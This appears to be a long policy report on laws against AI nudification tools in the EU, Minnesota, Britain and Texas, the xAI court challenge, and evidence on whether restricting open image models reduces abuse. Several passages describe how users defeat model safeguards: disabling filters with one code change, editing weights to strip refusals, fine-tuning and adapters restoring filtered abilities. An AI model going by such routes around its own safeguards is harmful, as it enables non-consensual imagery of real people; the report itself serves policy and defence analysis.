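Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 adds two prohibited practices to Article 5 of the AI Act. Point (ba) covers AI systems that make or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. Point (bb) covers systems that make or alter child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

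A provider is someone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under their own name. Providers can break the new rules in two ways, set out in paragraph 1a of Article 5:

- They fail the purpose test if they supply a system intended to make the banned material.
- They fail the safeguards test if the banned material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system, users can get it without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

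The safeguards test is much stricter than the rule in the Grokster case, because a provider that lacks a safeguard can be in breach even if it never wanted anyone to make such images.

Recital 12, in the regulation's explanatory introduction, lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, detecting abuse and acting on reports. Someone who publishes a model's weights can rely only on the first two, which they have to do before release.

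The rule is narrower for deployers, who use AI systems in their work. They break the ban only if they use a system in order to make the banned material. Producing it by accident doesn't break the ban, and neither does using a poorly protected system for something lawful. The AI Act's definition of a deployer also excludes personal, non-professional use. The ban therefore doesn't cover a teenager who makes a nude image of a classmate at home, although criminal law may apply, and it mostly works by limiting the tools the teenager can find.

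The ban doesn't cover consensual images, some medical uses, cartoonish pictures, or pictures of people nobody can identify. It also doesn't cover edits that don't make an existing intimate image more explicit, such as a change of background. Only the depiction of the person has to be realistic, so the ban still covers a fake nude that shows a real person on the moon.

The ban doesn't cover partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity, which matters for the Grok episode. A picture of a stranger in a bikini, made without her consent, appears to fall outside the ban, though many people would call it sexual abuse. The exclusion makes the rule easier to apply but leaves some victims without its protection.

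### Fines and enforcement

Article 99 of the AI Act sets a maximum fine for banned practices of €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. A nudification app company with an annual turnover of €1 million would therefore face a fine of at most €70,000, which might not deter its owner. Authorities can also order a provider to withdraw a system, and national laws may add other penalties.

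The EU's AI Office supervises systems built into very large online platforms, and most systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model behind them, so it would presumably handle a case about Grok on X. It can inspect a company's premises, demand access to its systems and impose daily penalties until the company complies. National authorities supervise most other systems, including a small undressing app built on someone else's open model.

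A withdrawal order works best against a hosted system. For an open model, it could stop the provider from supplying the file but wouldn't affect existing copies.

### Applying the EU tests to four cases

The ban is only days old, and the following readings are analysis, not rulings.

An undressing app invites users to upload a photograph and returns a fake nude. The AI Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider states in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. If the provider advertises the app for undressing women, it fails the purpose test, and nobody has to investigate the provider's private motives. If the provider called it a photo editor instead, it would still fail the safeguards test, because the nude images are foreseeable and users get them without modifying anything.

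If the provider says the app is for consenting adults, it would be expected under Recital 12 to have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown. A box the user ticks probably wouldn't be enough, since the user isn't the person whose consent matters.

A developer might train an image model partly on pornography and publish the weights with a separate filter. The model can edit photographs of real people, and users can switch the filter off by changing one line of code. Recital 12 expects safeguards to withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them without a significant technical modification. Changing one line hardly looks like such a modification, so the filter alone would probably fail the safeguards test.

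The developer could cite recital 12, which takes open-source releases into account, but does so in a sentence about correcting misuse that someone has observed or reported. A developer who can't recall copies may have a good excuse for leaving them in circulation, but a poor one for choosing a weak safeguard before release. The developer could have removed the pornography from the training data, as Stability AI did for Stable Diffusion 2.0.

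Another developer releases an open model but removes sexual images from the data before training, so the model is bad at drawing nudes even without a separate filter. Someone would have to fine-tune it to make convincing ones. The developer has a much better case, because fine-tuning a model on new images looks like a significant modification.

Most users can download an adapter that restores the missing ability instead of fine-tuning the model themselves. The regulation doesn't make clear whether "significant" refers to how much the system changes or how much work the user has to do. If it refers to the user's work, a model could pass when it is released and fail a month later because someone has uploaded an adapter. Measuring the change to the system would be fairer to developers, but the ban would then have little effect on a model that people can easily convert.

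**An adapter of a named person.** A user publishes an adapter that reproduces a real woman's face, under her name. Sexual sample images on the page would be good evidence that making such images is its intended purpose. If the page shows only ordinary portraits, the adapter would probably pass the purpose test. It could still fail the safeguards test, because it has no filter of its own and sexual images are foreseeable if people commonly use it with a sexually explicit model. This assumes that an adapter is an AI system, which is doubtful.

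### Whether weights or an adapter are an AI system

The AI Act regulates both AI systems and general-purpose AI models, but the new points in Article 5 mention only systems. According to a recital in the original Act, models are essential components of AI systems but need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems themselves. On a literal reading, a developer who uploads only weights hasn't supplied an AI system. An adapter is even further from being one, because it does nothing without a model.

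Two passages cast doubt on the literal reading. Paragraph 1a refers to a system's training and architecture, which the model's developer usually decides. Recital 12 mentions open-source releases, data cleaning and refusal training. These references suggest that lawmakers wanted to influence how people build and release models. They don't prove it, because some companies both train a model and build the app around it, and some people release complete apps as open source.

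Developers also tend to publish more than weights. A model's page may include code for running it, a filter and a browser demo, and a court could reasonably treat that package as a system. Whether the ban applied would then depend on which files the developer published, and a developer might avoid it by leaving out a few that users can easily find elsewhere. A court might refuse to let the ban depend on this, but it would have to explain why the recital doesn't settle the matter.

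Volunteers may have another defence, because the AI Act defines "placing on the market" as supplying something for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Alibaba's release of a video model would very likely count, but a hobbyist who shares an adapter for free may not be engaged in a commercial activity. Older models raise a further problem because their developers first supplied them before the ban, four years before in the case of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

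These doubts don't protect someone who combines weights and adapters into an undressing app and sells access to it, because that person supplies an AI system whatever the legal status of the parts. The ban is therefore more certain to cover apps, which most abusers without technical skills rely on, than to cover the model developer or the person who trained the adapter.

### Open-source developers and "adequate" safeguards

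AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation in Berlin and Zurich, supported the ban but worried about its effect on open-source developers. Its April policy brief, *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), points out that nobody can guarantee that users won't get around a safeguard. It argues that the law should punish providers who fail to take adequate precautions, rather than every provider whose system is misused. It also opposes banning systems that people can misuse only with considerable effort.

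They also want a clear rule that anyone who removes a model's safeguards and builds a new application is liable, and that Article 5 applies to the new system rather than the original. This makes sense if the safeguards were hard to remove, but less so if the original developer published a filter knowing that people could switch it off in seconds.

The final regulation meets some of these demands. It requires explicit consent, excludes invented people and allows general systems with adequate safeguards. The words "without requiring significant technical modification" also protect developers whose safeguards are hard to remove. But Article 5 does not expressly move liability from the original developer to the modifier. A modifier who supplies the altered system commercially would be a provider in their own right, but that doesn't necessarily release the original developer from liability.

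Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann wanted apps that edit pictures of real people to request consent from everyone shown, except in art and satire. The regulation sets this expectation only for systems intended for intimate images. Their broader rule would have covered the bikini pictures, but it would also have required a family photo app to request consent from everyone pictured.

Developers can also complain that Article 5 doesn't define "adequate". Under Recital 12, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood, but someone still has to decide how much reduction is sufficient. Article 5 itself is stricter. It requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, and courts don't treat recitals as binding.

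The state of the art is also hard to apply as a standard for open models. If it means the best safeguards on any system, developers of open models may never meet it, because hosted services can check every request. If it means the best safeguards on open models, the standard may be low, given how little the developers of open video models report doing. An intermediate standard would be what a careful developer could have done before publishing the weights, such as filtering the training data and testing the model after harmful fine-tuning. This reading fits the duty of care best, but the regulation doesn't spell it out, and the uncertainty is hardest on volunteers who can't afford lawyers.

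### Minnesota's ban

Minnesota chose a simpler rule. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, signed in May 2026, forbids anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service from letting users access, download or use it to "nudify" an image, or from nudifying an image for a user. It also forbids anyone from advertising a service that nudifies images. To nudify means to alter or generate an image so that it shows an intimate part that was not in the original image of an identifiable person, realistically enough that a reasonable person would believe the part belongs to the person depicted.

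The law applies even if no one intended or knew about the abuse. It has no exception for consent, and adequate safeguards are no defence. It doesn't mention AI, so it avoids the European problem of deciding what counts as an AI system.

The main exemption in Minnesota's law is for tools that require technical skill from the user, defined as a substantial use of individual technological or artistic skill in shaping the output. This protects ordinary photo-editing programs, because making a convincing fake with them takes practice. The same program could lose its protection if its maker added a button that produced the fake automatically. The law therefore judges a tool by how easy it makes the harm, much as the philosopher Michael Klenk proposed.

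The Minnesota Attorney General's Office described the reasons for the law in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Three women told legislators that a man they knew and trusted had made sexual images of them, and one testified that he had done the same to more than 80 other women. Legislators also received evidence that more than half of victims don't know who made the images. Punishing users does little for those victims, which is a good reason to restrict the tools as well. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* describes the law as a shift away from penalising only individuals, and notes that Texas and California have also passed laws aimed at operators of nudification services.

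The evidence also helps explain why the ban has no consent exception. In one study cited to legislators, fewer than half of nudification apps asked whether the user had consent. An exception that relied on users' answers would be easy to abuse. The legislature could still have required a reliable check, as the EU did.

A victim can sue for up to three times the actual damages, plus punitive damages. The state can also seek a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. News reports often omit that this figure is a maximum.

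Minnesota's law gives open tools no special treatment, and the word "download" seems to cover them directly. But the law applies to people who own or control a tool, and the developer of an open model no longer controls the copies, though they may own the copyright. A host clearly controls its website, but if it carries other people's uploads, it might rely on Section 230, a federal law that limits websites' liability for what their users post. *Nudification technology* (Davis and Pampuch, 2026), a summary by the state's nonpartisan legislative researchers, explains that Minnesota's law leaves that protection unchanged.

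The skill exemption is also unclear for downloaded models. Installing one can take some technical knowledge, but the exemption is about skill in shaping the output. Someone who spends an hour installing a model and then types a short request has used little skill on the image itself. On that reading, the ban would cover most open image models that can make realistic nudes of real people, even if their developers had tried to prevent such images.

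### xAI's free-speech challenge

xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. According to Fortune (2026), the company doesn't dispute that the state has an interest in banning the distribution of fake nudes of real people without their consent. It argues that the law "extends far beyond that goal", in words quoted by the Free Speech Center, and so violates the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

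TechSpot reports that xAI worries the law could cover pictures of shirtless men and harmless pictures of people in swimwear. The worry has some basis, because Minnesota takes its definition of an intimate part from its criminal code, which includes the inner thigh and the breast of any human being. The EU's list is narrower and specifies female breasts. xAI also calculated that a company whose users made 100,000 such images could owe $50 billion if every image drew the maximum penalty.

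American courts generally apply strict scrutiny to a law that restricts speech because of its content. The state must then show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. A content-neutral law faces intermediate scrutiny, which is easier to pass. It must serve a substantial interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. xAI accepts that the state's interest is legitimate, so the outcome may depend largely on how closely the law fits that interest.

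Minnesota's lawyers argue that the law regulates conduct rather than speech because it restricts what a tool can do. They cite decisions in which courts did not treat the function of computer code as speech, including cases about code for 3D-printed guns and a program that broke copy protection. One of those courts compared supplying such programs to selling lock picks for breaking into bookshops.

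The comparison works well for an app that only undresses people, but less well for a general image editor, because whether the editor breaks the law depends on what the finished picture shows. The lawyers reply that the law targets a harmful use of nudity, whatever ideas the picture might express.

They also argue that xAI can't claim to defend its users' rights, because it forbids users to nudify real people and has sued some who did. Even if Grok already blocks these images, safeguards sometimes fail, and under this law each failure could cost xAI up to $500,000 despite every reasonable precaution. xAI told the court that it would suspend features for users in Minnesota because of the risk of penalties.

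xAI is challenging the law as a whole, so it has to show that the unconstitutional uses of the law are substantial compared with the legitimate ones. The state's lawyers point out that the First Amendment doesn't protect child sexual abuse material, for example. xAI's best examples are probably images that the EU allows, such as a realistic nude made with the subject's consent. The EU regulation shows that a narrower ban is possible. That would help xAI most under strict scrutiny, since a content-neutral law doesn't have to be the least restrictive option.

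If the courts accept that an image tool's functions are conduct, states will find it easier to regulate downloads as well as hosted services. Otherwise, developers of open models will have a stronger free-speech defence.

### What the courts have decided

So far the courts have ruled only on whether Minnesota may enforce the law while the case continues. On 31 July, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law, which took effect the next day. Frank explained in *Order* (2026) that the company had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law, which suggested the harm wasn't immediate.

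On 4 September Frank also refused a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the law during the lawsuit. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes the ruling. Frank again relied on the delay, found that xAI hadn't shown irreparable harm, and concluded that the public interest and the balance of harms tip "steeply in favor of the State".

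Frank didn't decide whether the law violates the First Amendment, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026). He called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later, MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reports. He also didn't discuss how likely xAI was to win, according to AI Challenge Watch's case tracker, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

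xAI appealed the same day. On 2 October the federal appeals court for the region, the Eighth Circuit, put the law on hold during the appeal, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). xAI had disputed the finding that it sued too late, and said that its image tool had "rigorous protections" against sexualised images of real people.

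The appeals court's order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). The judges may have doubted that the law is constitutional, or disagreed with Frank about the delay or the harm to xAI. The order is not a ruling that states can't ban nudification tools, just as Frank's ruling was not a victory for the ban on free-speech grounds.

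### Tools made for abuse in Britain and Texas

Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, takes a narrower approach to tools for making child sexual abuse material. It creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying anything "made or adapted" for creating such images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The wording resembles the Budapest Convention's rule on programs for cybercrime. The offence covers electronic information as well as programs, so it could apply to an adapter trained on images of abuse, whether or not it counts as an AI system.

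Like the Convention's rule, this test applies more easily to people who modify a general model for abuse than to the model's original developer. The British offence therefore gives developers less reason to add safeguards than the EU ban does, but unlike the ban, it covers private possession.

British ministers said in January 2026 that they would also make it an offence to supply tools designed to create intimate images without consent. That description would not easily cover a general image editor that makes such images because its safeguards are weak.

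Texas relies much more on intent. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes. A developer who also intends the system for a lawful use can deny having that sole intent. Under the Act, a defendant also isn't liable merely because someone else used the system in a prohibited way.

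The Texas rule protects developers of general open models almost completely, but it gives the maker of an undressing app the obvious defence that the app is also for consenting adults. Prosecutors in the older cases could rely on a product's design or likely customers. Under the Texas rule, those facts matter mainly as evidence of what the developer intended.

| Law | Test | Target | Open releases |
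| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU, purpose test | The provider intends the system to make the banned material | Providers of AI systems | Covered, but bare weights and adapters may not be AI systems |
| EU, safeguards test | The material is foreseeable and repeatable without significant modification, and adequate safeguards are missing | Providers of AI systems | Covered, with the same doubt, though the duty to correct misuse takes open release into account |
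| EU, rule on use | The deployer uses the system to make the material | Professional users | Same rule for open and hosted systems |
| Minnesota, on hold | Users can make realistic nudes of real people without technical skill | People who own or control a tool or website, and advertisers | No exemption, and downloads are covered, but developers may no longer control copies |
| Britain, child abuse tools | The tool is made or adapted to create the images | Makers, modifiers, suppliers and possessors | Purpose-built models and adapters covered, general models mostly not |
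| Britain, nudification tools, as announced | The tool is designed to create intimate images without consent | Suppliers | Would cover purpose-built tools, but probably not general models |
| Texas | The sole intent is to produce unlawful sexual material | Developers and distributors | No exemption, but a developer with any lawful purpose has a defence |

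## Whether restricting an open tool reduces harm

The EU and Minnesota bans are based on the assumption that people will do less harm with a tool if it is harder to get. Many developers of open tools reject this, because copies already exist and a determined person will find one. They are right about the copies, but a restriction can still reduce harm if many abusers aren't determined enough to look for one. The effect also depends heavily on whether the restriction applies to a general model or to a tool built for abuse.

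### The futility argument

One participant in the face-swapping project told Widder and colleagues that even if the project deleted everything, people would still make deepfakes with other programs. Another recalled that when GitHub removed a program popular with music pirates, its code spread widely. Others thought a ban would drive the work underground, or that "this genie's out of the bottle".

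Widder and colleagues observe that these developers saw their own work as insignificant because someone else would do it anyway. Projects, companies and governments would have to decide together to stop the technology, and they don't coordinate, so each developer could feel that quitting alone was pointless.

The "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, as Kamachee and colleagues call it, assumes that someone who loses access to one tool will find another. A skilled programmer probably will, but a teenager who would have used an app on impulse may not. Kamachee and colleagues reject the argument largely because a substantial fraction of the people who make these images are teenagers. They cite research on piracy in which removing links to pirated copies from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%, even though anyone willing to look could still find them.

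Research on piracy shows that many people give up on something free when it takes more effort to find. People looking for a nudification app might search harder, though, because they have no lawful substitute, whereas someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it.

Some participants said that restrictions would only delay deepfakes, but even a delay has some value. If convincing fakes of private people had become easy to make two years later than they did, two more year groups would have finished school without facing them.

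In his essay for Stack Overflow, Widder suggests treating misuse as a matter of probability. No measure stops every attack on a computer system, so security specialists start with the flaws that are most harmful and most likely to attract attackers. By the same reasoning, a restriction is worthwhile if it makes some harmful uses less convenient or more costly.

The argument that restrictions are futile is much stronger where a few determined people do most of the harm. Someone planning a biological attack has a strong reason to keep looking for an unrestricted model, and one successful attack could be catastrophic. Restricting copies after release would do little to stop that person, so any useful precaution has to come before release.

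### Marginal risk, step by step

If people could do the same harm just as easily without an open model, restricting the model would not reduce that harm. Kapoor and colleagues therefore propose assessing a release by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds compared with closed models or older technology.

Their method has six steps. The assessor first names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, and then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The fourth step is to look for evidence that open models add to the risk. The assessor then considers how easily people could defend against the added risk, and finally states the uncertainties and assumptions.

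Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases in February 2024:

| Step | Fake intimate images | Automated search for software flaws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat | Individuals or online groups make images of people they know and of public figures | Hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit |
| Existing risk | People already used Photoshop and face-swapping, and one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images | Attackers already had automated tools, and need only one flaw |
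| Existing defences | Platforms can remove images, and a non-profit coordinates removals | Companies layer their security, pay people who report flaws, and search for flaws themselves |
| Evidence of added risk | People fine-tune open models to depict a specific person, non-experts can use the results, and there are documented victims | None found of malicious users succeeding with open models |
| Ease of defence | Hard for general models, which can run on a phone, but feasible for models tailored to abuse | Fairly good, because defenders can use the models too |
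| Assumptions | People will go on misusing models that are already public | Defenders keep better access to the best tools, and invest in using them |

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" concluded that open models added considerable risk for non-consensual intimate images but little for the search for software flaws. This is partly because a company can fix a flaw that a model finds, while there is no comparable way to protect a photograph from being used to make a fake nude.

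The conclusion about software flaws is out of date. AI models have become far better at programming since early 2024, so the assumption that defenders will stay ahead needs new evidence. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, cites a warning from the International AI Safety Report that future open-weight releases are likely to help even moderately skilled people carry out cyberattacks or biological experiments.

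The evidence that misuse poses a high risk was also thin. Kapoor and colleagues found that six of seven earlier studies of misuse left out part of the risk analysis. The risk could still be high, but nobody has yet shown that it is.

The result also depends on the baseline for comparison. OpenAI postponed its open-weight model gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety tests. It fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks, concluded that it was no more dangerous than models already available, and released it. Petropoulos and colleagues call this baseline "a moving target". Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability without publishing comparable tests.

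As with the rival face-swapping apps, each release can add very little risk while the total keeps rising. An assessor can avoid overlooking this increase by also estimating what the risk would be if no open model had this ability.

Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their method doesn't weigh a release's risks against its benefits and can't account for dangers nobody has thought of. They warn against assuming that a hosted model is safer, and Grok later illustrated why.

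### Three generations of Stable Diffusion

The best evidence that a developer's choices affect misuse comes from Stable Diffusion. Stability AI trained version 2.0, released in November 2022, on images that it had filtered to remove adult content. Kamachee and colleagues counted the sexual and non-sexual variants of each generation on Civitai. They published the sexual counts and the ratio of sexual to other variants, from which one can work out the last two columns here:

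| Version | Training images | Sexual variants | Other variants, approximately | Sexual share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.x | From the web, including pornography | 37,075 | 75,700 | 33% |
| 2.x | Filtered to remove adult content | 186 | 930 | 17% |
| SDXL | Filtering not described | 19,015 | 27,600 | 41% |

Searches for sexual images on Civitai gave a similar result. Three search terms returned 128 results for version 2.x, at least 179,345 for version 1.x and at least 300,000 for SDXL, which Stability AI released in July 2023. Kamachee and colleagues think the company had gone back to training on sexual images by then, although its technical report doesn't cover this.

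Version 2.x had about 1/200 as many sexual variants as version 1.x, but that figure overstates the filter's effect. Version 2.x also had about 1/80 as many variants of other kinds, so most of the drop occurred because few people built anything on it. If it had attracted as many non-sexual variants as version 1.x and kept its own ratio of sexual to non-sexual variants, it would have had about 15,000 sexual ones, still less than half the number for version 1.x.

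The filter may have caused some of this unpopularity. One Reddit user wrote that people had abandoned the model because it couldn't make sexual images, but another complained that it was also poor at celebrities and artists. Kamachee and colleagues caution that changes in the model's architecture or the community's preferences may also have contributed.

These figures can't show whether abuse fell overall, because people could still use version 1.x. The futility argument was right about version 2.x in that respect. But many of the same people presumably moved to SDXL, which suggests that they wanted something better than version 1.x. If Stability AI had also filtered SDXL, those people might have had to rely on an ageing model for longer. Filtering a new model can deny abusers an improvement even though it can't undo an earlier release.

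### Civitai's ban and the copies

Payment firms pressured Civitai before it banned models of real people in May 2025. The site first banned content depicting incest, self-harm and some fetishes. It also stopped people from earning money from content showing real people, and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Civitai still lost its card processor, and from 23 May users could no longer pay by card for memberships or for "Buzz", the currency they spend on generating images, as 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports.

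When Civitai announced a ban on all models of real people, 404 Media called it a major blow to the makers of non-consensual pornography, though nobody could yet measure the effect. According to 404 Media, users had already begun copying the files when Civitai hinted at changes, and more than 5,000 of them ended up on Hugging Face as a result. Hugging Face's rules forbid sexual content made without consent, but Kamachee and colleagues report that some of the models stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

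The re-uploads show that a ban on one site won't eliminate a set of files, but they don't show that the ban failed. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell had counted almost 35,000 models of real people on the two sites, so the copies amount to about a seventh of that. The comparison is rough because the counts used different methods and at least one other website archives Civitai's models. A copy is also less useful to a casual abuser who doesn't know where to look. Comparing downloads before and after the ban would be better evidence of its effect than counting surviving files.

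Civitai could have removed the files first and explained afterwards, but uploaders of harmless models would then have had no chance to object. Hosts could also share lists of the files they remove, so that users couldn't upload identical copies elsewhere.

Hugging Face has had trouble enforcing its rules in other cases. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reports that most of the users Transformer had identified in an earlier investigation still seemed to have accounts, though Hugging Face had removed some or all of their content. According to The Next Web, the non-profit AI Forensics audited Hugging Face's Spaces, which are apps that people can run in a browser, and found that only 3% moderated their own output. Spaces generally run on servers rather than on users' computers, so users couldn't easily switch off a filter. Hugging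 Face has therefore given up a form of control that it still had after the models' weights were released.

### The first day of the EU ban

On the morning of 2 December 2026, the day the EU ban began to apply, nine of the ten most-visited nudification websites were still accessible in Germany and Italy (Mantzarlis, 2026, *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*). The figure comes from an analysis by Indicator, a publication about digital deception, and the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide.

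The researchers also uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture of a person to ten sites. No site rejected it for its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The sites' main safeguard seemed to be checkboxes and pop-up warnings asking users to confirm they had consent.

The researchers tested the sites with a picture of an invented person to avoid undressing a real one, but the ban covers only identifiable people. A site that accepted this picture might still reject a photograph of a real person, though nothing suggests that these sites would. Mantzarlis therefore says it isn't clear whether the sites can prevent abuse, and suggests that regulators inspect how they process photographs or test them with pictures donated by volunteers. Die Grünen's press release *Schilling/Grüne* (2026) goes further than this evidence allows by saying that none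 of the tested sites has effective safeguards.

Only one site appeared to be offline, and it was governed by Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Perhaps its operator was the only one a European regulator could easily act against, but one case isn't enough to show that.

A first-day count is weak evidence of whether the ban will work. Visits to these sites and any replacements over the next few months will be much more informative. Regulators were also poorly prepared. Lithuania's regulator had said that the practical arrangements for enforcement were not fully defined, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*, and Die Grünen say Austria had still not named a responsible authority when the ban began. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment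 until 8 January 2027.

Earlier laws give some reason to doubt that restrictions reduce harm. Shultz (2026), in *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, searched for 5,872 members of national parliaments in the EU and found 138 women and nine men who were depicted in deepfake pornography or associated with it. Exposure was no lower in countries with laws specifically about deepfakes. Shultz blames weak enforcement. Other possible explanations are that a website in one country can show politicians from any other, and that a country may pass a law because it already has a serious problem.

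Most of those laws also deal with images after someone has made them, while the EU ban deals with the tools. Some websites now help visitors make their own images. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) found 22 members of the European Parliament on "gateway" pages, which put a politician's biography or portrait beside a link to a nudification app. A law that only requires websites to remove fake images doesn't cover these pages, because they contain none.

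### What licences, hosts and payment firms can reach

A licence that forbids certain uses mainly affects companies whose lawyers read it. A ban on surveillance could discourage an established company from using a model for that purpose, but licence terms would hardly affect a teenager with a nudification app.

At least two of the websites that Indicator tested sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The businesses behind these sites already ignore the risk of a large fine, so they are unlikely to worry about a licence. A developer could in theory sue them for breaking its terms, but it would first have to find out who runs the sites.

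App stores, search engines, hosts and payment firms reach more of the people who abuse these tools, because users without technical skills rely on them to get the apps. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* says app stores are often the main way people get these apps. On the day the ban began, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta for information on what they were doing to keep people from finding the apps, but did not order them to act.

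Many nudification sites also depend on well-known companies. In an earlier sample of ten, five used services from Cloudflare, which helps keep websites running, and six let users log in with a Google account, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*. A site that loses one of these services can replace it, but the replacement may be slower, harder to find or less trusted by customers.

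Ding and colleagues write that when a restriction removes one app, another usually replaces it quickly. They recommend studying how the services depend on one another, so that lawmakers can foresee the effects of restricting one. For example, an app store ban would be less effective if search engines still led people to the same service on the web. Shultz found that 47 search records from a deepfake website still appeared on Google more than a month after the authorities seized the site and took it down.

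None of these companies can stop a person from using a model at home once they have downloaded it. Payment firms are also limited to pressuring sites that charge money.

### How much retraining defeats a safeguard

A developer can do something about home use only by changing the model before publishing it. Casper and colleagues' work on open-weight models, which Kamachee and colleagues follow here, therefore focuses on safeguards that users can't easily remove. One way to compare safeguards is by how much work it takes to defeat them:

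| Safeguard | What defeats it | Retraining needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Licence terms | Ignoring them | None |
| Separate output filter | Changing one line of code | None |
| Trained refusals | Editing the weights with free software, sometimes within minutes | None |
| Removing an ability after training, by most current methods | Unusual prompts or a small amount of fine-tuning | Sometimes only a few examples |
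| Removing an ability with a method designed to resist retraining | Longer fine-tuning | More than 2,500 steps for one method |
| Filtered training data | Fine-tuning on the missing material, or someone else's adapter | Not well established for image models |

Filtering leaves a model without certain knowledge, so an abuser has to teach it something new instead of uncovering an ability it already has. Kamachee and colleagues cite 2025 work by O'Brien and colleagues as evidence that this makes misuse substantially harder. They also accept that enough fine-tuning can always enable a filtered model to make sexual images, and that researchers don't yet fully understand how filtering affects an image model's resistance to retraining.

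A weak filter may do little to reduce harm. Alibaba's filtering didn't stop its Wan video models from becoming popular for sexual content. The company didn't explain its method, so outsiders can't tell whether the filter missed too much or later adapters restored what it had removed.

Developers can also try to remove an ability after training, which researchers call unlearning. Most methods are fragile, but tamper-resistant training is meant to make the removal last. In one 2025 experiment that Kamachee and colleagues cite, an image model resisted up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual images and could still learn from harmless ones. A step is one round of adjustments to the model's weights. For comparison, the developers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained it for 595,000 steps beyond version 1.2. The number of steps alone doesn't determine how much computing is needed, since a step can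 involve few images or many, but resistance to 2,500 steps is unlikely to stop a well-equipped enthusiast.

Only one person has to do this retraining, because others can download the result. Petropoulos and colleagues report that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with its refusals removed appeared after OpenAI released it.

Technical safeguards and hosting rules therefore work better together. If a released model can already make sexual images of real people, a host can prevent this only by removing the whole model. If the model needs an adapter to make them, the host can remove the adapter and leave the model available for everyone else. People would still share adapters elsewhere, but anyone who wanted one would have to find it and judge whether a file from an unfamiliar site was safe.

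A staged release gives a developer time to find problems before they become permanent. The developer offers the model as a hosted service first, perhaps with a way for customers to fine-tune it, and watches how people use it before deciding whether to publish the weights. This helps only if the developer is willing to delay or cancel the release. Kamachee and colleagues also want developers to test a model after harmful fine-tuning, as OpenAI did.

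Petropoulos and colleagues propose stricter conditions for more capable models, and suggest that in future developers might give some weights only to verified users. That limit would be hard to maintain. Meta restricted access to its first LLaMA model in 2023, but Kapoor and colleagues cite that release as an example of how weights can become public anyway. Once a verified user shares a copy, the developer has no reliable way to recall it.

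### What restriction costs

Restrictions also affect people who do no harm, including the security and safety researchers who rely on open models. Petropoulos and colleagues point out that these models also give start-ups, teachers and governments tools they otherwise couldn't get. If a developer cancels a release because of a risk that turns out to be small, these groups all lose something, but their losses are less visible than the harm done to an abuser's victims.

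An image model needs much the same abilities to make sexual images of a consenting adult as of someone who hasn't agreed, so filtering sexual content from its training data also makes it worse at lawful erotic work and perhaps at some other art. Kamachee and colleagues add that courts in some places would probably treat a consensual fake nude as protected speech. The loss to lawful work seems smaller than the harm to victims, since an artist who wants to make erotic images has other models and other methods. The case for filtering would be weaker if every developer did it and nobody offered an alternative for consenting adults.

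Payment firms can block lawful work more broadly. Under their pressure, Civitai banned fetish content, including content involving menstruation and diapers, which has nothing to do with whether an image shows a real person without consent. A payment firm mainly has to protect its own business, so it has little reason to distinguish content that hurts someone from content that embarrasses the firm. A law with a clear definition and a right of appeal would be slower, but the people affected could challenge it.

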